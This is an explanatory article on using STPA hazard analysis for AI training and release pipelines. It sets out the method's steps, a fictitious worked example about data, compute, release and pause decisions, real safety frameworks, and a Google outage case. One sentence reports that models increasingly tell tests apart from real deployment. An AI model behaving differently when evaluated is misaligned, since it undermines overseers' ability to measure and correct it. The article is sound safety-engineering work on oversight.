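# System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis of AI Training and Deployment Pipelines

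## The objection that hazards cannot be analyzed before training, and the method offered in reply

System-theoretic hazard analysis is a group of engineering methods for finding how the people, software and rules that keep a system within safe limits could fail to do so. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed the underlying theory in the early 2000s, and engineers working on aircraft, cars and medical equipment have since adopted it. Engineers use the best-known method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to look for hazards before an accident, and preferably before the system's design is finished. More recently, researchers have applied STPA to artificial intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, lists it among the methods for analyzing AI risk.

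In AI training and deployment, the system under study is the pipeline of people, teams, software and decisions that turn data and compute (the processing power of specialized chips) into a model in use, from data intake to monitoring after release. People in the pipeline decide which datasets to admit, which training runs get chips and whether to release the model. They may or may not then receive reports on how the model behaves. People disagree about whether analyzing the pipeline before training is useful, because it produces a neural network, and nobody specifies a neural network's behaviour in advance.

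### The case against analysis before training

Everything an ordinary program does follows from instructions that a programmer wrote, whereas a neural network gets its behaviour from training. During training, the network processes very large amounts of data, and whenever it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its units. Millions of these adjustments determine what the network can do and what it tends to do.

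In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the leading AI developer Anthropic, borrows his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener chooses the species, the trellis and the light but cannot predict the plant's exact shape. Developers do not understand the mechanisms that form inside a model, so Amodei argues that they cannot meaningfully predict unintended harmful behaviour and struggle to rule it out. His remedy is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, which also cannot begin until there is a trained network to examine.

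*AI and World Models* (2026) presents a stronger version of this objection. Engineers normally trust a device because they have a theory that makes general predictions about it. For a large neural network, that theory consists of billions of weights, and the only way to predict what the network will do with a given input is to run it on that input. Further training does not help, since it can only make the theory more complicated. On this view, a test shows only how the network behaves on the inputs tested.

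The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's risk assessment of its own coding model, states that unsafe propensities "tend to emerge unpredictably as models scale". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that unexpected abilities, propensities and limitations often become apparent only after a system is in use. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, concludes that researchers can learn what an advanced model can do only by testing it or observing it at work. If this is right, reviewers looking for hazards before training could read the design and sample the data, but could not identify in either the ability or disposition that will later do harm.

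The argument figured in the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The bill's central requirement was a "positive safety determination", as it is called in an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The developer had to have reasonable grounds for ruling out that its model had a hazardous capability or was close to having one. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that this meant certifying a model's safety before testing had begun. The AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, in a comment collected in Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a critical review of the bill, thought it "likely naive about what is actually possible" before the model is trained. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

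The objection is strong, but its holders sometimes overstate it, since some forecasting from data is possible. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes an attempt to predict, before training, how a set of harmless-looking instructions would change the behaviour of Qwen3-14B, an existing language model. One part of the data did not mention safety, yet training on it raised the model's rate of unsafe responses from 40.75% to 44.85%. The forecast was 52.10%. For another part, which discussed safety topics, the rate rose to 41.85%, against a forecast of 47.25%. The method correctly predicted that both rates would rise and which would rise more, but it greatly overestimated the increases. For the first part, it predicted a rise of about eleven points, and the actual rise was about four. The experiment also dealt with further training of a finished model, which is an easier problem than forecasting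 the behaviour of a new one. Its results partly support the objection, because a person reading those instructions would have found no reason for concern.

Tests of the finished model are less reliable than the objection suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release results do not reliably predict risk in real use, and notes that models now more often distinguish a test from actual deployment. If the argument of *AI and World Models* holds, it applies to tests too. A developer that gives up on analysis before training and relies on testing afterwards therefore moves the uncertainty to a later stage, when much of the money is already spent and the pressure to release is higher.

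### Decisions as the object of analysis

The reply starts from the same premise as the objection. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA to AI by working through three projects, and found that developers control data and design choices but not what a model learns. People involved in the projects likewise said they could see little of what the model had learned internally and could influence it even less. Rismani and colleagues concluded that analysts should draw the system boundary around the processes of development and use, where somebody has control, rather than around the model.

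Amodei is unlikely to dispute the facts. In a footnote to his essay, he says that developers set the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the high-level training algorithm. The disagreement is over whether such choices are worth analyzing before their results are known.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) point out in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that when a company calls a harm an unintended consequence, it is saying that nobody anticipated the harm, which doesn't show that nobody could have. Their example is an application that uses a large language model to recommend hiking trails. They treated the model as an unreliable component that may ignore its instructions or make up facts. That assumption was enough to identify the hazard that the application sends people onto trails in dangerous conditions. The analysis could not have told them which trail or how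 often, but they did not need to know this to identify the hazard.

The method relies on conditional rules, such as a rule that a release team must not approve a model with a certain dangerous ability unless a certain safeguard is in place. An analyst can write that rule, and examine how the team might come to break it, without predicting whether the next model will have the ability. The objection applies to the determination in SB 1047, which was a claim about the model, but not to a claim about what the release team must do. Stanley's own alternative to the bill, that people should not use models for things they haven't been validated for, is also a conditional rule, and a company could adopt it before buying any chips.

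However, someone has to think of the dangerous ability before the rule can include it, and someone has to be able to detect it before anyone can apply the rule. How much knowledge of the model this takes varies from case to case, and it is the main thing to look for in the published analyses and incidents.

### Accidents without broken parts

STPA is based on an account of accidents called the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which was meant to improve on methods such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. In FMEA, engineers list the ways each component of a system could fail and work out what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from the accident and reason back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. In both, they can attach a probability to each failure and combine the numbers. Leveson and Thomas (2018),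 in the standard handbook for STPA, argue that this works when components fail at random, operate more or less independently, and behave the same alone as they do in the whole system. Software and people do not meet these conditions, and in any case nobody could supply the probabilities for a network that does not yet exist.

The handbook gives an example from the coast of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Although no part was broken, the devices disabled all the cars when a ferry carried them with their engines off, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

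STAMP treats such accidents as failures of control. In STAMP, safety is a property of the whole system and depends on how the parts interact, so those interactions must be kept within limits, called safety constraints. For example, aircraft must keep a minimum distance from one another, and a chemical plant must not release toxic substances. A controller is anything that decides and acts to enforce a constraint, such as a valve regulator, a pilot or a government agency. A broken part is one of several possible reasons a constraint is violated. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found, and many more. However, they developed the method, and the evidence they cite is a series of presentations at MIT workshops on STAMP.

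STAMP is a theory and has no procedure of its own. STPA provides one for use before an accident, and Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) provides one for use afterwards. Investigators use CAST to work out which factors contributed to an accident or incident, including why the controls did not prevent it.

### Losses and hazards

The first of the four steps in STPA is to define the losses that the analysis is meant to prevent. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Death and injury are the usual examples, but the handbook also includes a failed mission, a leak of sensitive information or a damaged reputation. The analysts then work back from the losses to hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside it. For example, engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control whether the wind carries radioactive material to a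 city or out to sea, so they record the release of the material as the hazard.

Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint. For example, the hazard "Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" becomes a requirement that the aircraft keep its distance from them. A second kind of constraint specifies what someone must detect and do if the hazard occurs anyway.

Leveson and Thomas say a hazard should describe the whole system, not its components. "Brake failure" is a cause, and naming causes at this stage makes it easy to overlook others. They also rule out the word "unsafe", because it doesn't specify what makes the system unsafe, and treat more than about seven to ten hazards as a sign of too much detail. Hong and colleagues, who used a language model for much of the listing for their trail application, got 1,159 hazards from 145 losses and merged them into 50. One of the 50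 is the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring performance. By the handbook's standard, that is a missing control, which is a possible cause of a hazard. They had deliberately modified the method to identify a wider range of hazards. But their list shows how easily causes and hazards get confused, and an analysis that confuses them early will have trouble explaining how hazards arise.

### The control structure

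In the second step, the analysts draw a map of who controls what, with each controller placed above the things it controls. Downward arrows show control actions, such as commands, approvals or limits, and upward arrows show feedback about the state of the controlled process. For example, air traffic control is above the flight crew, which is above the aircraft's automation, which is above the brakes and engines. A controller can therefore also be a controlled process for the controller above it.

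An arrow on the map shows only that a channel exists, so an order may still fail to arrive or be obeyed. Even so, the map alone can expose faults. A controller may lack the information it needs to decide safely or the power to act on warnings it receives, and two controllers may be able to give the same machine contradictory orders. According to the handbook, the map can start with just one controller, one control action and one controlled process, and the most efficient time to begin is before detailed design decisions are made.

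Each controller also has a process model, which in STPA means whatever the controller believes about the thing it controls. (In an AI pipeline the term invites confusion. The process model is the release team's picture of the trained network, for example, and never the network itself.) A process model is one of four conditions for control that writers on STAMP take from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whose *An Introduction to Cybernetics* appeared in 1956:

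- **Goal:** the controller has something to achieve or a constraint to enforce.
- **Action:** it can affect the state of the process.
- **Model:** it has a model of the process, from which it can judge what its actions will do.
- **Observability:** it can find out what state the process is in.

The handbook's running example, an automatic braking system for airliners, meets all four conditions in normal operation. Its goal is to slow the aircraft within a set time of landing. It can apply the brakes, and it has a process model of whether the aircraft is on the ground, which it updates using sensors for wheel speed and weight on the wheels. In these terms, the objection about neural networks is that the people in charge of a training run have a poor process model and poor observability. That is a serious finding about a control structure, and an analyst can record it and examine its consequences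 before the run starts.

### Unsafe control actions

The third step is the most mechanical. The analysts ask when each control action on the map would lead to a hazard. An action can do so in four ways, shown here with the handbook's examples for the automatic brakes.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not provide the action | The system does not brake after landing, although the crew has armed it |
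| The controller provides the action, and that is hazardous | The system brakes during a normal takeoff |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The system starts to brake too long after touchdown |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | The system stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

The second type includes actions that are right in kind but wrong in amount or direction, such as braking too weakly, or harder on one side than on the other. The fourth applies only to actions that last for some time. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses the same four types. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but an analyst can still miss a dangerous circumstance within any of them.

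A well-formed entry has five parts. One example is "the automatic brakes provide the brake command during a normal takeoff", followed by a reference to a hazard. The source is the automatic braking system, the type is "provides", the control action is the brake command, and the context is a normal takeoff. The reference links the entry to the hazard of slowing down when the aircraft is already too fast for the crew to abandon the takeoff safely. The context is the most important part because braking is dangerous only in some conditions, and the entry has to specify them.

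The context must also describe the true state of affairs. "The system brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is incorrect in form, because the wrong belief is a cause and belongs in the next step. This rule is important for AI because it lets an analyst write "when the model has a certain ability" as a context without yet settling whether anyone would know that it does.

The method is a worst-case analysis throughout, so at this stage the analysts do not ask how likely an action is or remove it from the list because a safeguard exists. The crew can brake by hand if the automatic system fails, but that safeguard may also fail, and nobody would design the automatic system to fail because of it. Each entry is then negated to give a constraint on one controller. For example, the automatic brakes must not brake during a normal takeoff.

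### Loss scenarios

The last step is to describe loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would take an unsafe control action or why a safe one would not take effect. In the second case, for example, the system sends the brake command, but a stuck valve or incorrect wiring stops it from working.

For the first sort of scenario, the handbook lists four possible causes. The controller itself may break down. Its decision rule may be faulty, or may have become so as conditions changed. It may be following a bad instruction from another controller. Or its process model may be wrong. For example, the automatic brakes may do nothing after landing because the system's process model wrongly shows that the aircraft has already stopped. This can happen if the wheel speed briefly reads zero while the anti-skid function is working. In another scenario, the wheels slide over water on the runway and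 turn too slowly for the system to register a landing. The handbook describes an actual accident of this sort. The software had no indication that the aircraft had landed, so it prevented the pilots from reversing the engines' thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

Neither scenario requires a component to fail. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) recommends using STPA on AI partly because the state of a system and its surroundings can lead to an unsafe control action and a loss even when every component in the control loop operates properly. An analyst who writes "the system did not know the aircraft had landed" still has to explain why the information was missing, because otherwise there is nothing to fix.

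Rismani and colleagues found that this step carried over to AI with little change, but they added a separate class of loss scenario for models whose abilities outgrow earlier safeguards and assumptions. Conventional STPA deals mostly with systems whose abilities stay fixed, whereas a model's abilities may change when a developer retrains it, updates it or offers it for new uses. An analyst can write down such a scenario before the first training run, along with the name of the team that would have to notice the change and the feedback that team would need.

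## A worked example: data, compute, release and feedback

Two of the analyses mentioned above begin once a model exists. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* covers the deployment of a model inside a company, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* covers the operating phase and leaves the other phases to future work. Rismani and colleagues, by contrast, studied the development of AI systems as well as their operation. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* also cites a 2025 essay by Elif Ayvali, *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis: Uncovering Systemic AI Risks*, as an application of STPA to the broader process of AI development.

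The example below runs from the first dataset to the weeks after release. It starts at the point the objection concerns, when a company has planned a training run but has no model yet. The company, its staff and its figures are fictitious, so the example can illustrate how an analyst works and what the analysis produces, but it is not evidence about how real companies behave.

### Losses and hazards

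The company sells access to a language model over the internet. It has planned a ten-week training run for its next model, reserved the chips and collected part of the data. The training software will save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained network, every four days. Staff will try out the checkpoints in their own work, so a model can be in use long before any customer sees it.

The system includes the data, the chips, the model and the people who make decisions about them. Customers, thieves and the websites that supplied the data are outside the system boundary because the company does not control them.

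The company wants to prevent two losses:

- **L1:** People come to serious harm through something the model does or helps somebody to do.
- **L2:** Personal or confidential information reaches people who have no right to it.

Three hazards could lead to them:

- **H1:** A model is in use whose safeguards do not match its measured abilities (L1, L2).
- **H2:** A model in training or in use has moved further from its last evaluated version than the agreed limit allows (L1, L2).
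- **H3:** A training dataset contains personal or confidential records that the company has no right to use (L2).

H2 includes a limit on how much the model can change after its last evaluation, so that it describes something the company can avoid. A network in training changes all the time, so without the limit H2 would count every training run as a hazard. Leveson and Thomas exclude states that a system has to be in to do its job, such as "aircraft in flight". The company measures the change in days of further training, which anyone can read off a log. It can leave the number blank for now, as the handbook does in its own constraints, where the brakes must slow the aircraft within "TBD seconds" of landing.

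The difficult word in H1 is "measured". It lets a reviewer check for the hazard by comparing the evaluation report with the list of safeguards. But it also excludes any ability the evaluation missed, even though that ability could hurt people just as badly. Without the word, H1 would cover missed abilities, but nobody could say with confidence whether the company was in the hazardous state. The example keeps "measured" because a release board can act on it. This makes a real concession to the objection in the first step of the analysis, before anyone has drawn a map.

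### Who has to know what

Each of the four controllers in the example has one control action. The handbook derives the feedback a controller needs from the controller's responsibility and what it must believe to carry that out. An automatic brake that must release and reapply pressure in a skid has to know when the aircraft is skidding, so it needs the speed of the wheels. The same reasoning gives the following for the company.

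| Controller and action | What the controller has to know | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The data team admits a dataset | What this version contains, and what the company may do with it | A scan of the version delivered, and the supplier's licence |
| The compute committee grants chips to a run | Whether the evaluation team can keep up with the run | The length of the evaluation queue |
| The release board opens a model to users | What the model can do, and which safeguards work | The evaluation report, and a test of each safeguard |
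| The duty officer pauses a run | Whether an evaluation is overdue or has found something, and whether the run has really stopped | Alerts from the evaluation team, and a reading of chip activity |

Suppose that under the company's draft plan the committee receives prices, schedules and chip utilization figures, but not the evaluation queue. The analyst has found a fault in the plan by filling in one row, and the fault does not depend on what the model turns out to be like.

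However, writing "alerts" in the last column leaves much of the design undecided. Hong and colleagues judged the first monitoring design for their hiking application naive because nothing in it ensured that an operator checked the dashboard regularly or kept paying attention after too many notifications. For the duty officer, someone has to decide who covers nights and which alerts should wake that person.

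The committee and the duty officer can both stop a training run, the committee by withdrawing the chips and the officer by pausing the job. According to the handbook, such an arrangement lets either controller act quickly without asking the other, but a typical problem is that each may assume the other is already responding.

### Four actions and four ways to go wrong

The next table sets the four actions against the four types of unsafe control action. Each entry names the hazard it leads to. The italicized word shows what someone would need to judge whether the company had committed the unsafe action: *records* (the company's documents and logs, with no knowledge of the model needed), *measurement* (a test of the model once it exists) or *training science* (a general finding about how training works).

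| Control action | Not provided | Provided | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data team admits a dataset | The team leaves out examples of refusals on which a planned safeguard depends (H1). *Training science* | The team admits a dataset containing customer records that the company may not use (H3). *Records*<br><br>The team admits a dataset that will weaken the model's refusals (H1). *Training science* | The team admits a dataset before the scan for personal records has finished (H3). *Records* | Does not apply, since admission is a single decision |
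| The compute committee grants chips to a run | The committee gives no chips to an evaluation that is due (H2). *Records* | The committee grants chips to a run that will produce checkpoints faster than the evaluation team can test them (H2). *Records* | The committee grants chips before anyone has planned safeguards for the abilities that a model of this size is likely to have (H1). *Training science* | The committee leaves a grant in force after an evaluation has found an ability that the safeguards do not cover (H1). *Measurement* |
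| The release board opens a model to users | The board holds back a corrected model while the one in use has an ability that its safeguards do not cover (H1). *Measurement* | The board opens a model with an ability for which a required safeguard is missing (H1). *Measurement* | The board opens a new model before the evaluation team has reported on it (H2). *Records* | The board keeps a model open after updates have taken it past the agreed limit (H2). *Records* |
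| The duty officer pauses a run | The officer does not pause a run whose evaluation is overdue (H2). *Records* | The officer pauses a run and, with it, an evaluation of the model in use that shares the same chips (H2). *Records* | The officer pauses a run more than a set time after an evaluation has found an ability that the safeguards do not cover (H1). *Measurement* | The officer ends a pause before a new evaluation has shown that the safeguards cover the ability (H1). *Measurement* |

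Two of the entries describe hazards that come from withholding a model or pausing a run. If the model in use has a serious fault, a board that delays releasing the corrected version prolongs the danger. A pause can also disable a safeguard along with the run. The handbook describes a 2013 aircraft battery incident in which the malfunction that produced the smoke also shut down the unit powering the system for clearing it. Similarly, an officer who stops everything on a group of chips could stop an evaluation, perhaps without knowing that it was running there.

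The cell is empty because this example treats admission as a single decision rather than a standing permission. Suppose a supplier withdraws permission to use a dataset a month after the data team admitted it. If admission were modelled as a standing permission, the analyst would write that the dataset stays admitted too long. Modelling it as a single decision requires a fifth control action, removing a dataset, and the analyst would write that the team removes it too late. The handbook makes the same point about brakes, which a designer can control with one continuous command or with separate start and stop commands. The analysis catches the problem either way. This example has only four actions, so it does not cover withdrawn permission.

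Every entry has to lead to a hazard, and the analyst can use this rule to check both the entries and the list of hazards. For example, "The committee refuses chips to a run that customers are waiting for" leads to none of the three hazards, because the company listed no loss for missed sales. The analyst can either drop the entry or go back and add the loss. If an entry seems plainly dangerous but leads to none of the hazards, the list is incomplete.

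### A loss scenario and a constraint for each action

One loss scenario for each action is enough to show how such entries could come about.

*Data.* The data team admits a dataset containing customer records because it believes the dataset is clean. The dataset was clean in March, when the company's software scanned it, but the supplier has since added transcripts of support calls and delivered the new version under the old name. Everyone followed the procedure, but the software scans a dataset only on first delivery, so it did not scan the new version. The constraint is that the data team must not admit any version of a dataset unless someone has scanned that version for personal and confidential records.

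*Compute.* The committee grants chips to a run that the evaluation team cannot keep up with. Evaluations took two days for the previous model, and the committee's process model still contains that figure. The new tests take five days, and the team can do only one at a time. The run produces a checkpoint every four days, so the first result arrives five days after its checkpoint, and the delay grows by a day with each one after that. The tenth result arrives 14 days after its checkpoint, and the seventeenth and last arrives 21 days after, when the run has been over for almost three weeks. A long enough run will exceed any limit the company writes into H2.

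Under the constraint, the committee may grant chips to a run only if the evaluation team can test its planned checkpoints without a growing queue. One simple way to comply is to test every second checkpoint, which gives the team eight days to do five days of work. But the run can then be up to 13 days ahead of the latest checkpoint that has a result, and the company has to decide whether the limit in H2 allows that.

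*Release.* The evaluation team reports that the model can find security flaws in other people's software, so the company's rules require a filter on requests. The safeguards team builds the filter for the company's website and reports that it is finished. Business customers reach the model through a separate programming interface, which has no filter. Relying on the safeguards team's report, the board releases the model through both channels. The resulting constraint is that the board must not release the model through any channel unless the required safeguards have passed a test on that channel.

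The officer correctly orders a pause and the run stops, but the scheduling software treats the stop as a crash and restarts the job from the last checkpoint. The officer's screen shows "pause requested", so the officer may believe the run is still stopped and act on that belief. The handbook describes a similar error in the 2012 crash of a Tupolev airliner in Moscow. The pilots expected the thrust reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, but the reversers had not deployed, and the power drove the aircraft forward. The constraint for the company is that a paused run must stay stopped until the officer or the release board lifts the pause. The officer also needs feedback from the chips themselves, because the scheduling software can report only the commands it received.

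Competent staff in any industry might have thought of some of these scenarios, and the one with the supplier could happen to a company that trains no models. That is a fair criticism of the example's originality, but it also explains why the analysis can start so early. All four scenarios depend on what people believe, what software reports and how long work takes. Only the release scenario mentions an ability of the model, and the analyst could substitute a different one without changing the rest.

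### The timing of feedback

Several entries in the table contain the words "too late", and the analyst has to say how late that is. Leveson and Thomas name delayed feedback among the reasons why a process model goes wrong. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* lists delay in feedback and delay in control actions as separate causes of trouble, and points out that changing the software of an AI system may involve whole teams of people. The delays add up, which gives a simple test. Control is adequate only if

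time to measure + time to decide + time to act < time to harm.

Suppose the company releases small model updates to customers immediately and evaluates them afterwards, which it may do as long as it stays within the limit in H2. One update gives the model an ability that the safeguards do not cover. A customer who notices the ability could use it to do serious harm in seven days. The evaluation takes five days, the release board needs two days to meet and decide, and engineers need one day to roll the model back. The rollback is therefore finished on the eighth day, one day after the harm occurs, even though nobody has made a mistake or fallen behind the planned schedule.

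| Design | Measure | Decide | Act | Total in days | Less than seven? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 | No |
| Instant rollback | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 | No |
| Shorter evaluation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Yes |
| Duty officer may withdraw an update | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 6.5 | Yes |
| Shorter evaluation, and duty officer may withdraw an update | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | Yes |

The table shows that even an instant rollback would come too late, since measuring and deciding already use up the seven days. Yet an engineering team with money to spend on faster response would probably start with the rollback, because it is a technical job and involves no argument about authority.

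Letting the duty officer withdraw an update saves a day and a half without any new technology. But it also lets a fairly junior person take a product away from customers based on one result, which will sometimes be wrong. The company can mitigate this by having the board review each withdrawal afterwards. Shortening the evaluation to three days presumably means leaving out tests that somebody thought worth running, and the company can't respond to an ability it hasn't detected.

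The figures so far are also too optimistic, because they assume that the evaluation begins as soon as the update goes out. STPA is a worst-case method, so the delay should be measured from when the hazard begins. If the evaluation team starts a new round once a day, an update may wait almost a day. Adding a day brings the six-day design to seven days and the 6.5-day design to 7.5, so both now fail. The design with both changes takes 5.5 days and still passes. Without the wait, it has 2.5 days to spare, so the team must start rounds less than 2.5 days apart. Each round takes three days, so some will overlap, and the company needs enough staff and chips to run two at once. If the team started a round only once a week, the worst case would be 11.5 days.

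Two more redesigns change the timing. One is to evaluate every update before release. Dangerous abilities that the evaluation detects would then never reach customers, but every harmless update would arrive five days later than it does now. The company would still need to respond quickly to problems after release, because a model can become more dangerous without an update, for instance when customers connect it to a new tool.

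The company could also release each update to a small share of customers first. This would slow a harm that needs many accounts, such as a flood of fraudulent messages. If one determined customer can do the damage alone, a small release makes it less likely that this customer has access, but if the customer does have access, the harm still takes seven days. An analyst who works from the worst case has to assume that the customer has access.

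The company can pass the test and still be unsafe, because the board may misread the result or the rollback may fail. The sum includes neither possibility.

The seven days to harm is the least reliable number in the calculation because it depends on what the model can do and on the people who misuse it, and nobody can measure either before training. The company can, however, measure its own eight-day response time in a drill with its current model. So before training, the analyst can report that the plan cannot control any harm that takes eight days or less. The release board can then adopt a rule before the model is ready. Whenever the evaluation team reports a dangerous ability in a model, it must also estimate how quickly someone could do harm with it. If that estimate is not longer than the company's response time, updates to the model must wait until they have been evaluated. Applying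 the rule will still depend on an estimate that may well be poor.

### What it takes to judge each entry

An analyst can write all sixteen entries in the table before training, but the evidence needed to tell whether the company has done what an entry describes varies. Records are enough for eight entries, five require a measurement of the model, and three depend on general findings about training.

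The entries that need only records concern whether and in what order checks took place, and whether there were enough chips and staff for them. An auditor could examine the data entries before the run starts and could see from the plan alone that the evaluation queue will grow. But six of the eight entries refer to H2, which contains a limit. The company needs some knowledge of how fast a model's abilities can change during training to choose a sensible limit or judge an existing one, although it can see that a run has passed the limit without knowing anything about the model.

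All five entries that call for a measurement refer to H1. Critics of the method regard such entries as empty until the model is known, but the company can prepare the measurement in advance. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* says that the analysis can supply requirements for model evaluations and show where a company needs capability thresholds, and that the evaluation results then update the controllers' process models. For the entry about a missing safeguard, the company can decide now which abilities to test for, what score counts as having one, who receives the result and which safeguard goes with each ability. If it waits until the results are in, the people making these decisions will have a launch date in mind, which may bias them.

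The remaining entries depend on the state of training science. Developers have long trained models to refuse requests by showing them examples of refusals, so a data team can be fairly sure that leaving those examples out will weaken that safeguard. A dataset that will weaken refusals without seeming to is much harder to recognize. The forecast for Qwen3-14B described earlier got the direction of the change right but greatly overestimated its size. A forecast of that quality would justify a closer look at a dataset, but a team that rejected data because of it would discard a lot of data that does little harm. Developers can generally expect a training run with more compute to produce a more capable model, but they can't safely predict at what point a particular ability will appear.

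A company can try to measure the doubtful dataset's effect instead of predicting it from training science. It might train a small model on the data, test it and reject the data if refusals drop. This precaution is sensible and takes little compute compared with a ten-week run. But the company still has to judge whether the result will carry over to the large model, which is again a general question about training.

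Half the entries need only records, but that proportion means little because the table is invented, and an analyst could raise it by adding ten more entries about missing signatures. The entries also differ in severity. Releasing a model without a required safeguard is probably worse than most of the clerical failures put together, and that entry needs a measurement.

An analyst can also move an entry from one group to another by rewriting it. Checking for "The board opens a model with an ability for which a required safeguard is missing" takes a measurement. If the entry is rewritten as "The board opens a model without a signed statement that the required safeguards are in place", an auditor needs only records, and the check would be far easier. But the board can comply with the second rule even when the signed statement is false. The company should keep both rules and treat the signature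 as evidence about the safeguard, not a replacement for it.

### Comparable roles in real safety frameworks

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage the most serious risks from their models. The release board and duty officer in this example are fictitious, and they are useful only if something like them exists. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reports that there is not yet an established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI, so the roles are not fixed and each company draws its own control structure.

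An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, internal safety procedures for incidents, and a way for staff to report possible breaches of the policy to that officer anonymously. The fictitious company has no anonymous reporting channel. One could help with eight of the table's entries, which concern things that ordinary employees would see, such as an unfinished scan or an evaluation that was never started. In STPA terms, an anonymous report is feedback that skips intermediate levels, which is useful when the person who should pass on the bad news is responsible for the problem.

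*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the first version of the policy, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. That commitment applied to a whole company and a stage of its work, whereas the duty officer in the example pauses one run, within hours, because of one result. A company that made only the commitment would still have to work out who gives the order to pause at the weekend. If it had only the duty officer, it might pause and resume a run several times without ever asking whether the run should continue.

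The example has nobody above the release board, but the real company's map has an extra level there. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects members of the company's board of directors, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). It also required regular briefings to the trust. These changes let the trust learn more, but none of them lets it stop a release, so an analyst would next ask what the trust could do after a bad review and how long that would take. The delay inequality applies to this level too, with briefings in place of evaluations.

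Such maps go out of date quickly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions from September 2023 to July 2026, five of them since February 2026, so a control structure drawn in January would have been wrong by spring. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, following Leveson, recommends regular audits and a formal change-management procedure, because controls tend to decay as people grow complacent and their process models fall behind the system. A revised policy may well be better, but some staff will work from their memory of the old one for a while.

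The data team and the compute committee are harder to match. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* lists fourteen governance processes that the results of an STPA could inform, including capability thresholds, model evaluations, emergency procedures and outside scrutiny. The list has no separate entry for admitting data or granting compute, though two of its broader headings, on the conditions for safe development and on internal processes, roles and resources, could cover them. Every developer makes both decisions. Where a company treats them as matters of engineering and budget, an analyst who worked only from its safety framework might never meet the people who make them, and would leave out the part of the pipeline that comes before there is a model to measure.

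## Google's automatic compute quotas: an outage and what STPA found

The compute committee in the worked example is fictitious, but Google has a real controller, a program that decides how much computing power some of its services get. In 2021 the program helped cause a serious outage while working as its designers intended. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) describe the case in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article for USENIX, an association for people who build and run computer systems. Both work in site reliability engineering (SRE), the part of Google that keeps its services running.

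SRE teams usually manage failure with an error budget, the amount of failure a service may have before its developers must stop releasing changes. An error budget does not suit losses such as a privacy breach or destroyed data, for which the budget is zero. The teams also review past outages, but these reviews reveal little about kinds of outage that have never happened. Google first tried STPA in 2020, according to *STPA for Software Systems*, a conference workshop by Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025).

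### The program that cut quotas

Google gives some of its internal services a quota of computing resources. A program called the quota rightsizer monitors each service's usage and reduces the quota if the service consistently uses less than it has. In STPA terms, the rightsizer is the controller, the quota system is the controlled process and the reduction is the control action. Reducing a quota below what the service needs is unsafe, so the safety constraint is that the rightsizer must not do this.

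Any Google engineer would have agreed with that constraint before hearing of STPA. It is harder to work out how the rightsizer could violate it. Falzone and Treynor Sloss distinguish four kinds of scenario, according to which part of the control loop is at fault. In the table, the low usage figure is their example, and the other three are illustrations.

| Part at fault | What could happen |
|---|---|
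| The rightsizer | It receives correct usage figures, but its algorithm ignores a peak in demand that comes once a month |
| The feedback to the rightsizer | The usage figure is too low |
| The path from the rightsizer to the quota system | The rightsizer sends a command to restore a quota, but the command never arrives |
| The quota system | It receives a correct command and applies it to the wrong service |

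*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, a later Google and MIT workshop (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), teaches engineers to examine the parts of a control loop one at a time. They first assume the feedback is correct and ask why the controller would still act unsafely. Then they assume the feedback is wrong and ask how it got that way. This forces an engineer who has spent months on one part of the loop to look at the others.

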